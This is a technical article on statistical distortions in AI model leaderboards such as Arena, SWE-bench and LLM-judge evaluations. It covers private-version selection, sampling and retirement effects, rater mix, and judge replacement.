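For more versions, let Φ(x) be the probability that a single error is below *x* standard deviations, and φ(x) the height of the bell curve at that point. All *N* errors are below *x* with probability Φ(x)^N, which leads to

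expected inflation = s × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

The median of the highest of ten errors is a quick approximation of its average. Solving Φ(*x*)^10 = 0.5 gives Φ(*x*) = 0.933, so the median is *x* = 1.50, while the exact average is 1.54.

For Arena, the study puts *s* at about 347/√n rating points after *n* votes, assuming evenly matched opponents. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

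| Versions tested | Expected inflation | In Arena points, 1,000 votes each | In Arena points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 16.9 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00*s* | 22.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 24.7 | 14.3 |

The first few extra versions matter most. Going from one version to ten adds 1.54*s*, and going from ten to 50 adds only another 0.71*s*.

Correlated errors reduce the inflation. On a fixed benchmark, all versions answer the same questions, so a set of questions that happens to favor one version usually favors the others too. If every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, each error consists of a shared part with variance *ρs*² and a separate part with variance (1 − *ρ*)*s*². The shared part moves all the ratings equally, so only the separate parts contribute to the inflation, which is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). For 27 versions, it falls from 2.0*s*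 to 1.4*s* at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.6*s* at 0.9. Errors on Arena should be closer to independent, because different visitors with different prompts judge each version.

### What the Arena study found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* draws on 2 million battles (Arena's term for paired comparisons) covering 243 models from 42 providers. Arena's public data leave out private tests, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Besides Meta's 27 versions, they found ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because a model can name the wrong developer. The period included the run-up to Llama 4, so other companies may have tested more versions at other times.

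Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, so they had a stake in the result. Their position also let them run an experiment that outsiders could not. In March 2025, they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images and text, without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

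The organisers, then called LMArena, correctly pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. Each score had a margin of roughly 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. But ordinary noise is enough to cause the winner's curse, because a developer that published only the higher score, 1069, would be showing a score 8.5 points above the average of the two.

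The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. If the margins of error are 95% intervals, the 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference between the versions.

Nobody outside Arena and the companies saw the scores of the other private versions. The study therefore shows that Meta could pick the luckiest of 27 versions, but not how many points it gained by doing so.

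### Luck and real differences between versions

Developers rarely test identical copies of a model. When the versions differ, the highest-rated one also tends to be better, so part of the gain in rating reflects a real difference in quality.

If the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of *t*, their measured ratings have one of √(t² + s²). The winner's expected lead over the average version is the multiplier from the table, 2.00 for 27 versions, times that larger spread. On average, a share t² / (t² + s²) of the lead is real and the rest is luck. With 27 versions and 3,000 votes for each:

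| True spread between versions (*t*) | Winner's expected lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12.7 | 0 | 12.7 |
| 5 points | 16.1 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 20 points | 41.9 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Larger real differences leave less room for luck, because noise decides the winner less often.

This explains most of the disagreement over how much private testing inflates scores. In the study's simulation, testing 20 different versions raised the best score by about 50 points. The paper's main text and appendix both give this figure, but a summary box gives 100 points for ten versions. In their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the organisers criticised an earlier figure of 100 points for 20 versions. They objected that the simulation mixed real differences between models with random error, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

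The objection also applies to the lower figure. If each version had 3,000 votes, luck would account for only about 3 of the 50 points. Arena ran its own simulation with identical versions and found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the first table. Ratings based on fewer votes would gain more.

Even a real gain can be unfair, because a developer that enters one version has to guess which of its candidates voters will like, while a competitor with 27 entries can find out. The study argues that only a few favoured companies knew they could do this. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. The real part of the gain is also specific to Arena, since the version its voters prefer may not be the best at other work.

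Private testing also benefits developers because each version collects users' prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one private version to 19.4% with three. The researchers fine-tuned a small model with different amounts of Arena data. With none, it won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with an LLM judge. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, while its score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell slightly. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a static test and can't show with certainty how people would vote. If the gain carries over to human votes, it is a within change, since training altered the model itself, and correcting for selection wouldn't remove it.

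### Arena's current policy

In its reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, is broader but less precise. It treats the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" have come in after release, but doesn't specify how many. Developers may still test several versions, within Arena's capacity, and receive the results privately. The policy does not include the fixed limit on private versions, the public count of them or the permanent publication of every score that the study had recommended.

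New votes remove the inflation caused by luck in the private tests, but how quickly depends on whether the pre-release votes still count. Suppose the chosen version starts with 3,000 pre-release votes and a rating inflated by 12.7 points. If Arena pools those votes with 3,000 new ones, about half the inflation remains. A rating based only on votes cast after release would have no inflation from the private tests.

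### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

Readers of a leaderboard usually don't know how many versions a developer tried, or how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden versions a developer could have tried without invalidating a published lead.

The calculation starts with the winner's lead over a rival, divided by its standard error to give *z*. It then assumes the worst case in which the rival is still no worse than the winner's siblings: all *k* hidden versions are exactly as good as the rival. The probability that the best of them leads by at least *z* through luck is

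p = 1 − average over g of Φ((z − √r · g) / √(1 − r))^k,

where *g* is a standard bell-curve variable for the luck that all the leads share, and *r* is the correlation between the leads. The lead survives *k* hidden versions if *p* is at most 5%. With one version, *z* has to reach 1.64. With 27 and no correlation between the leads, it has to reach 2.90.

In practice, the versions' leads are correlated because each is measured against the same rival's score, and the correlation is stronger when the versions are similar. In Yang and Chen's main scenarios, 27 correlated versions require as large a lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

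The result is a curve instead of a single number because the correlation between the hidden versions is unknown and hard to estimate from public models. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and on the mathematics test GSM8K, which has 1,319. The versions' results had a correlation of 0.90 across all questions pooled, but only 0.46 for a leaderboard score that averages the two tests. The average gives both tests equal weight, although GSM8K is smaller and much noisier. As a result, GSM8K contributed 91% of the random variation in the average, and the versions agreed less on it than on MMLU.

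By the √(1 − ρ) rule, a correlation of 0.46 leaves more than twice as much inflation as one of 0.90. But the lower figure isn't always right. When Yang and Chen redrew whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation of the average score rose to 0.92.

They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by their average on six benchmarks. Of 394 claims that a model beats its neighbour in the ranking, 391 lacked statistical support even before any allowance for hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Hidden selection can therefore matter for only the other three claims, because ordinary noise could already explain the rest. The leaderboard may still separate strong models from weak ones, since neighbours on a list of 395 models are bound to be close.

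The first-place model led by 2.61 standard errors. In the main scenarios, that lead survives 13 to 17 hidden versions, but also allowing for errors in the estimated inputs can reduce that number to eight. The lead would survive 27 hidden versions, the number documented for Meta on Arena, only if every pair of them had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 with that allowance. The third-place model's lead of 1.81 fails with three hidden versions. On the leaderboard's second edition, the fourth-place model's lead of 3.01 survives 27 under every correction that Yang and Chen report for it.

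A lead that fails the test may still be real, and the method doesn't estimate how many versions anyone tried. It also assumes the developer fixed the set of candidates in advance. A developer that uses each result to build the next version can overfit the benchmark in ways the curve doesn't account for.

### The winner's curse among public entries

Selection inflates the top score even when every developer enters only one model, because the top score is still the highest of many. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks and had 173 entries at the time.

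The method, a form of bootstrapping, draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and ranks all the entries on that sample. It then compares the winner's score on the sample with the same entry's score on all 500 tasks. The average excess over 5,000 samples, scaled down to account for the full test's larger size, estimates the inflation. The samples are smaller than the test because resampling all 500 tasks would treat small accidental gaps between entries as real.

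Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score was 0.9 points too high, which puts the corrected score at 78.3%. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. Thirteen entries were too close to separate and formed the leading tier.

The correction for choosing the best entry is smaller than it would be if the entries' errors were independent, because all entries attempt the same tasks. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. With independent errors, the best of 13 equally good entries would score about 3 points too high. A correlation of 0.9 between their errors would reduce this to about 1 point, and real differences between the entries would reduce it further.

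To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Averaged over the benchmarks, the correction cut the error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Across 14 benchmarks, it lowered the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On 12 of those benchmarks, the leading tier contained more than one model. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) reports similar uncertainty on data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard's second edition. When the prompts were redrawn, the reported winner was truly the best model at most 58% of the time.

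The inflation falls only with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it from 0.9 points would take about 2,000 tasks of the same kind. The bootstrap also uses only the listed entries, so its correction is too small if some of them are the best of several private versions.

### Why the frontier score rises with the number of entrants

The frontier score becomes more inflated as the list gets longer, because every new model is another chance for a lucky record. If the models are equally good and their errors are independent, the record averages 1.54 standard errors above their true level with ten models and 2.51 with 100. At the SWE-bench leaders' standard error of 1.8 points, going from ten models to 100 would raise the record by about 1.8 points, even though no later model was better than the first ten. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, the rise would be only about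 0.6 points.

New records keep appearing even without progress. If all models are equally good and no scores tie, the nth entry has a 1/n chance of beating all the earlier ones, so the tenth has a one-in-ten chance. Over 100 entries, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about five, including the first entry.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues note that seven of these rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Those seven records may still be real, because the previous records were inflated too and much of the inflation cancels out in the comparison. Only growth in the inflation distorts the trend. But such a small rise is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one.

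Testing several versions privately and entering only the best inflates the record. If 20 developers each enter one equally good model, the record averages 1.87*s* too high. If each enters the best of 27 versions, the leaderboard still lists 20 models, but the record is in effect the highest of 540 scores and averages about 3.1*s* too high.

When models differ in true ability, having more entrants also raises the ability of the best one. A buyer who wants the strongest available model benefits, even if the typical new model is no better than last year's.

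## Unequal sampling and retired models in arena rankings

A model's arena rating also depends on how often and when it appears in battles. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has shown some models far more often than others. It has also stopped showing most of its older models, although past votes on them still count towards the ratings.

### How an arena picks two models

A visitor types a prompt without knowing which models will answer, and the site draws two. The simplest method gives every pair the same chance. The site's founders proposed a more efficient one in 2024, which favours the pairs where one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. *The Leaderboard Illusion* restates the rule:

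P(pair) ∝ √(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here *n* is the number of votes on the pair so far and *v* is the variance of its results. The difference is roughly proportional to 1/n^1.5, so a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be sampled as a pair with 400 votes and the same variance.

The study found no sign that the site used this rule. In early 2025 the site gave extra weight to new models and to the top ten. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience.

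Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, still mentioned sampling new and leading models more often. A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says only that sampling is typically uniform, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience.

### When unequal sampling causes bias

A Bradley-Terry fit looks for the strengths at which each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. For each model *i*,

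sum over rivals j of n_ij × (w_ij − p_ij) = 0,

where n_ij is the number of battles between *i* and *j*, w_ij is the share that *i* won, and p_ij is the share the formula predicts. If the formula holds and only chance separates the observed shares from the true probabilities, the true strengths satisfy this equation on average, whatever the numbers of battles.

Showing one model ten times as often as another therefore doesn't favour either of them. It only makes the rarely shown model's rating less certain, with a standard error about three times as large as the other's.

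Rankings can be biased when win shares also depend on the prompts, opponents or voters, and these differ between models. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding, and a model beats a rival in 60% of coding battles and 40% of all others, so the two are equally good overall. If the model's votes all come from a month when 80% of prompts were about coding, it wins 56% of its battles and appears 42 points stronger than the rival. Collecting more votes in the same month would narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

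Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports a study in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, while Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, worked better when the numbers were uneven. The worry was that a new model could look stronger than it is.

A model with few battles can get an extreme rating by chance. If it wins all of its first five, a plain Bradley-Terry fit gives it an infinite rating, because a higher rating always makes five straight wins more probable. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, which removes most of this problem, but more votes can't correct for differences in the prompts each model received.

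### Sampling rates and silent retirement

To measure sampling, *The Leaderboard Illusion* used the battles its researchers had collected in early 2025. For each developer, it reports the largest share of one day's battles in which any single model took part:

| Developer | Battles with the model | Battles collected that day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 52 | 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | 34 | 100 | 34.0% |
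| xAI | 22 | 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | 27 | 151 | 17.9% |
| Reka | 5 | 151 | 3.3% |

With about 40 models in rotation, equal sampling would put each one in 5% of battles, since each battle includes two models. The top figures are well above that, but they exaggerate the usual inequality. OpenAI's figure is for GPT-4.5 on the day after its release, and Google's is for an unreleased model. The samples are also small, with a margin of about nine points either way for 34 out of 100, and picking each developer's highest day favours days when chance raised the figure.

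Of 243 public models listed between January 2024 and April 2025, 205 averaged ten battles or fewer between March 3 and April 23, 2025. The study calls these models silently deprecated. The site's official list of retired models had only 47 names, so at least 158 of the 205 were not on it.

Counting both kinds of retirement, the site had retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. Under its policy, it could retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same price or less. According to the study, some of the silently retired models didn't meet these conditions.

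LMArena promised to explain retirement more clearly and to mark retired models. It also disputed a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, putting the figure at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as open. The published study attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%.

### How the prompts changed

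Retirement matters more because the kinds of questions voters ask change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that English fell from over 80% of prompts in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. The study also gives the combined share of all other languages as 23.9% and 43.5% on those dates, which implies a smaller fall in English, from 76% to 57%. Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site launched a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025.

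After August 2024, these figures come only from battles involving Cohere's models. Since visitors don't choose which models answer, their prompts should still be fairly representative. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* also found that just over half of prompts in mid-2025 were in English.

The subjects of the prompts are harder to track, because the language model that labels them can change too. LMArena saw the share of instruction-following prompts drop in 2025 and attributed most of the drop to a new labelling model. On its test set, the share of labels that were correct rose from 57% to 89%, while the share of instruction-following prompts that received the label fell from 89% to 70%. The old labeller therefore marked 1.57 prompts for every actual instruction-following prompt (0.886 / 0.566) and the new one marked 0.79, so the measured share would have halved even if users'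 prompts had not changed.

In late May 2025, the website also changed the models' task by letting users continue a conversation after voting, with two newly drawn models that saw the previous winner's answer. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini models did better when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model, so their scores partly depended on which models had answered before them.

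### Rankings within prompt categories

A change in prompts affects the ranking only if models have different strengths. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Who Defines "Best"?* using 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, collected between April and July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 53 categories, ranked the models by win rate in each, and compared each category's ranking with the overall ranking using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order.

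| Category | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | Over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front-end development | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. Some of the variation between rankings is noise, because each category has far fewer votes than the whole dataset, but MiniMax-M1's mathematics record is too lopsided for chance to explain.

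Mathematics made up about 7% of prompts at the time. If MiniMax-M1 won 82% of its battles on those prompts and, say, 55% elsewhere, raising the share of mathematics to 20% would increase its overall win rate from 57% to 60%. Against the same opponents, this would raise its rating by about 25 points without any change in the model.

### Retiring one model midway

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates what happens when a model is retired and the mix of prompts changes. Four invented models, A to D, compete in 2,000 battles. Most battles in the first half use one type of task, and most in the second half use another. In one scenario, all four models take part throughout. In the other, D is retired at the halfway point.

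The models have different strengths on the two tasks. The table shows the share of battles that the first model in each pair wins, counting a tie as half a win:

| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 45% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 60% |
| A against D | 60% | 80% |
| B against C | 70% | 60% |
| B against D | 90% | 20% |
| C against D | 70% | 10% |

In the study's simulation, retiring D moved A and D down the ranking and B and C up. To see why, suppose a simplified version in which the first 1,000 battles use only Task 1, the rest use only Task 2, and every available pair meets equally often in each half.

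If all four models stay, the Bradley-Terry order is A, B, D, C. A leads B by 9 points, and D leads C by 18. If D is retired halfway, the order becomes B, A, C, D. B leads A by 22 points, and C leads D by 139.

D falls because all its battles were on Task 1, where it wins only 27% of the time. It would have won 63% on Task 2. A retired model that did best on tasks that have since become less common would benefit instead, because its rating would still reflect the earlier mix of tasks.

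The order of A and B also changes, although both stay until the end. B won 90% of its battles against D in the first half and doesn't face D in the second, when it would have lost 80% of them. A doesn't face D in the second half either, when it would have won 80% of their battles.

Weighting all six pairs equally still gives B, A, C, D, so unequal numbers of battles aren't the cause. No weighting can make up for D having no battles on Task 2. If the tasks had stayed the same, D's retirement would have made the ratings less certain but would not have biased them.

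The simulation doesn't show how large the effect is on the real leaderboard. Its win rates are invented, and a swing from 90% to 20% is extreme. With only four models, each retirement also removes a third of every other model's opponents, while a model on the real site has dozens of opponents.

### When the network of comparisons splits

A Bradley-Terry fit can compare two models that have never battled each other if a chain of battles connects them. If A has battled B and B has battled C, the fit can place A and C on the same scale. If the models fall into two groups with no battles between them, the fit can't compare models across the groups. Adding 100 points to the score of every model in one group changes no predictions within either group, so any gap between the groups fits the votes equally well.

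A fit also fails if two groups of models have met but one group won every battle, because widening the gap between their ratings always makes the results more probable. A unique, finite solution exists only if, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

In a second simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* gave seven models true ratings from 1000 to 1450 and ran 2,000 battles. The fitted ratings recovered the true order when all pairs could meet, but misplaced the four weakest models when only some pairs could.

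In practice, two groups of models are more likely to be linked by a few battles than to be completely disconnected. If only 25 battles link two otherwise well-measured groups of similar strength, the estimated rating gap between them has a standard error of about 69 points, no matter how many votes each group has internally.

The study doesn't show that Arena's network of battles has ever split. A retired model gets no new battles, but its old ones stay in the data and, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, still help determine other models' scores. The network would split only if a new generation of models had never been compared with the old one. When models are replaced gradually, a 2023 model and a 2026 model stay connected, but through a longer chain of comparisons, each based on a different mix of prompts.

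### What Arena changed afterwards

Arena has revised its method several times, before and after the study:

| Date | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Adjustment for answer length and formatting | Several well-known models changed places |
| July 2025 | Limit on repeated prompts | About 10% fewer votes |
| July 2025 | Reweighting of battles | Wider confidence intervals and more ties |
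| January 2026 | More consistent filtering of votes | "Minimal adjustments" to rankings |
| May 2026 | Votes from direct chats included | Scores may "shift slightly" |

The first adjustment corrects for a preference for long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Chatbot Arena, added answer length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items to the fit. The log-odds that a model wins then depend on its lead in strength plus a separate term for each difference in style. According to Arena, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. These large movements came from changing what the rating measures, not from sampling or retirement.

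Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of a question about how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". Arena now limits how many copies it keeps of its most frequent prompts, so a popular puzzle no longer counts hundreds of times. This limit doesn't correct for a shift from English to Russian prompts.

LMArena now corrects for unequal sampling by weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often such battles occur. The step is included in *Arena-Rank*, the public code behind the leaderboard. Confidence intervals became wider because chance results in rare battles now count for more. The leaderboard now also shows the best and worst rank that each model's confidence interval allows, which makes the uncertainty of rarely shown models easier to see.

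According to Arena's current policy, reweighting keeps scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set". This is right for models that face the same prompts and voters, but too strong for a model that left before the prompts changed, as D's case shows. Arena now also promises a public list of all models retired from battles, which addresses the secrecy of retirement but not its effect on ratings.

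The May 2026 change widened the difference between old and new conditions. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of direct chats, in which a user talks to one model, into battles. Arena reported that these battles brought longer and harder prompts and more coding. It corrected for two biases in the new votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same developer as the earlier answers. Models that retired before March have no votes from these battles.

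Arena hasn't published before-and-after ratings for most of these changes, so how many points retired models gained or lost is unknown. The brief descriptions suggest that most changes since 2025 moved the rankings only a little, though Arena warned in January 2026 that models with few votes could move more.

### Anchors and falling ratings

Ratings also depend on how Arena fixes the scale. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena fixed the rating of an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1114 and measured all other ratings relative to it. If new data narrow the gap between Mixtral and the models above it by 10 points, each of those models loses 10 points.

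Arena uses a broader anchor for its separate leaderboard of agents, which ranks models on longer tasks with tools. Arena updated that leaderboard's method on November 18, 2026, and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* reports that scores are now measured relative to a set of established models, so an odd result for one of them matters less. Those models still have to remain in use, or the anchor will reflect old conditions.

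Readers can mistake these movements for changes in the models. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, an independent chart of ratings over time, presents declines as hidden trends and discusses whether providers quietly switch to cheaper, weaker versions. That could happen to a model still in use, and new votes would then reflect a real decline. Readers can check by comparing the model with retired models that have similar ratings. Retired models receive no new votes, so if their ratings fall by the same amount, the likely cause is the anchor, the method or the other models' battles.

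## Changes in who or what does the judging

A score can also change because different people or programs do the marking. Suppose a strict group of raters marks 80% of a model's answers as safe, and a lenient group marks 95% of the same answers as safe. When each group supplies half of the ratings, the model's safety score is 87.5%. If the strict group's share falls to 20%, the score rises to 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 95 = 92%, although the answers are the same.

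The whole rise is mix change. With two groups, it equals the shift in their shares times the gap between them, here 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. (In arenas, the prompts often change along with the voters, which makes the two effects hard to separate.)

### Differences between groups of people

Much of the research on how raters differ starts from two datasets, DICES and PRISM. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 people in the United States rate the same 350 chatbot conversations. Safety experts also labelled the conversations, and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. Replacing the experts with the crowd would therefore raise the share of conversations labelled safe by 26 percentage points. The gap would probably be smaller in everyday use, because these conversations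 came from people trying to provoke the chatbot.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) reports on 1,500 people from 75 countries who talked to 21 models and rated the answers. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. Some of this is due to differences in topic or to noise, because participants chose what to talk about and rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot.

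*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger study, found smaller but clear differences in how demographic groups ranked models. It collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

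Which groups differ also depends on the question. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, while age, politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. For helpfulness, only age mattered. (The 18% comes from a regression on a five-point scale and probably describes odds, so it doesn't mean a gap of 18 percentage points.)

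Other studies seem to show that a rater's background has little effect on ratings. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. The raters' traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) found that, across eight safety datasets, demographics and cultural background each accounted for about 5% of the variance between raters.

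But a difference between groups can still move an average even if it explains little of the variance, because averaging many ratings cancels out individual quirks but not group differences. In the invented case with a 50/50 mix, group membership explains only 0.075² / (0.875 × 0.125) ≈ 5% of the variance in single ratings, yet the change in mix moved the score by 4.5 points.

Replacing one member of a small panel can change its average score considerably. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. One expert gave 92% of the responses a 2 for how well they kept boundaries, while another spread ratings across 3, 4 and 5. If someone who would give a response a 4 replaced an expert who gave it a 2, the panel's average for that response would rise by 0.67 points.

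A publisher can keep changes in the mix of raters from affecting a score by giving each group a fixed weight, however many ratings it supplies. Petrova and colleagues do this with census data. The method works only for characteristics the publisher has recorded, and weighting by each one separately may not be enough. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a study of 252 raters, found that ethnicity, gender and age have combined effects on safety ratings.

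### Two votes out of 57,477

When two models are nearly tied, a handful of votes can decide which one leads. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top model. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

In both votes, the second-placed model had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets strongly affect a Bradley-Terry fit because a loss to a very weak rival is almost a full win below the predicted result, compared with half a win for a loss in an even match.

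| Comparisons | Total | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, LLM judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

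These are worst cases, because the method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the ratings. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because of its expert raters and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also covers only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

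Arenas revise their rules for filtering votes, which changes the composition of the votes behind a ranking. When the top models are close, a new filter that happens to exclude a few upsets can change which one ranks first, even if the rest of the ranking barely changes.

### Why publishers replace LLM judges

Sometimes the old judge is no longer available. Sunkavalli (2026) lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the essay-grading study reported in *LLM Judges as Raters*, after the provider classed the model as legacy.

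Evaluators sometimes replace a grader because a better model has become available. In its August 2026 update, Artificial Analysis replaced GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for three tests in its index. It chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgement. Because one grader marks every model's answers, replacing it can change all the models' scores at once. The firm attributed the slight increase in scores to more robust grading, though the update also changed one of the tests.

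### The same answers under old and new judges

To isolate the effect of a judge, researchers have old and new versions grade the same answers. Sunkavalli had 12 LLM judges grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Five comparisons were between an older and a newer model:

| Old judge | New judge | Old average, relative to human scores | New average, relative to human scores | Shift |
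|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 |

All five shifts were too large to be due to chance. Two of the new judges were closer to the human average than their predecessors were, and three were further away. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference does not affect correlation. A publisher that checks only whether a new judge ranks answers as people do could miss a shift of 133 points.

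A new judge can also change the order of the answers. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three pairs of open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored them a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Most of that difference was a general shift, which a publisher can correct by recalibrating the scores. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote specific comments on each one. When it replaced its predecessor, 59% of the top 30% changed. Recalibration can't fix this, because the scores no longer distinguish between most of the proposals.

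Changing the judge in a safety test may affect scores in one category much more than in another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges mostly agreed about violence. In a category involving advice in regulated fields, Claude Haiku marked most responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice.

Some verdicts change even when the judge stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran the default judge on ArenaHard. The total moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. A version of the judge's instructions that asked for a verdict without reasoning, and left out several other instructions, lowered the total by 4.09 points. A comparison of two judges therefore needs identical instructions and a second run of the old judge, to show how many verdicts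 would have changed anyway.

### Judges that favour their own family

An LLM judge may give higher marks to models from its own developer. One likely reason is that related models write in a similar style and make similar mistakes, so the judge misses errors it would have made itself. But the higher marks may also be deserved, and only an outside standard, such as human grades for the same answers, can show whether the judge is biased.

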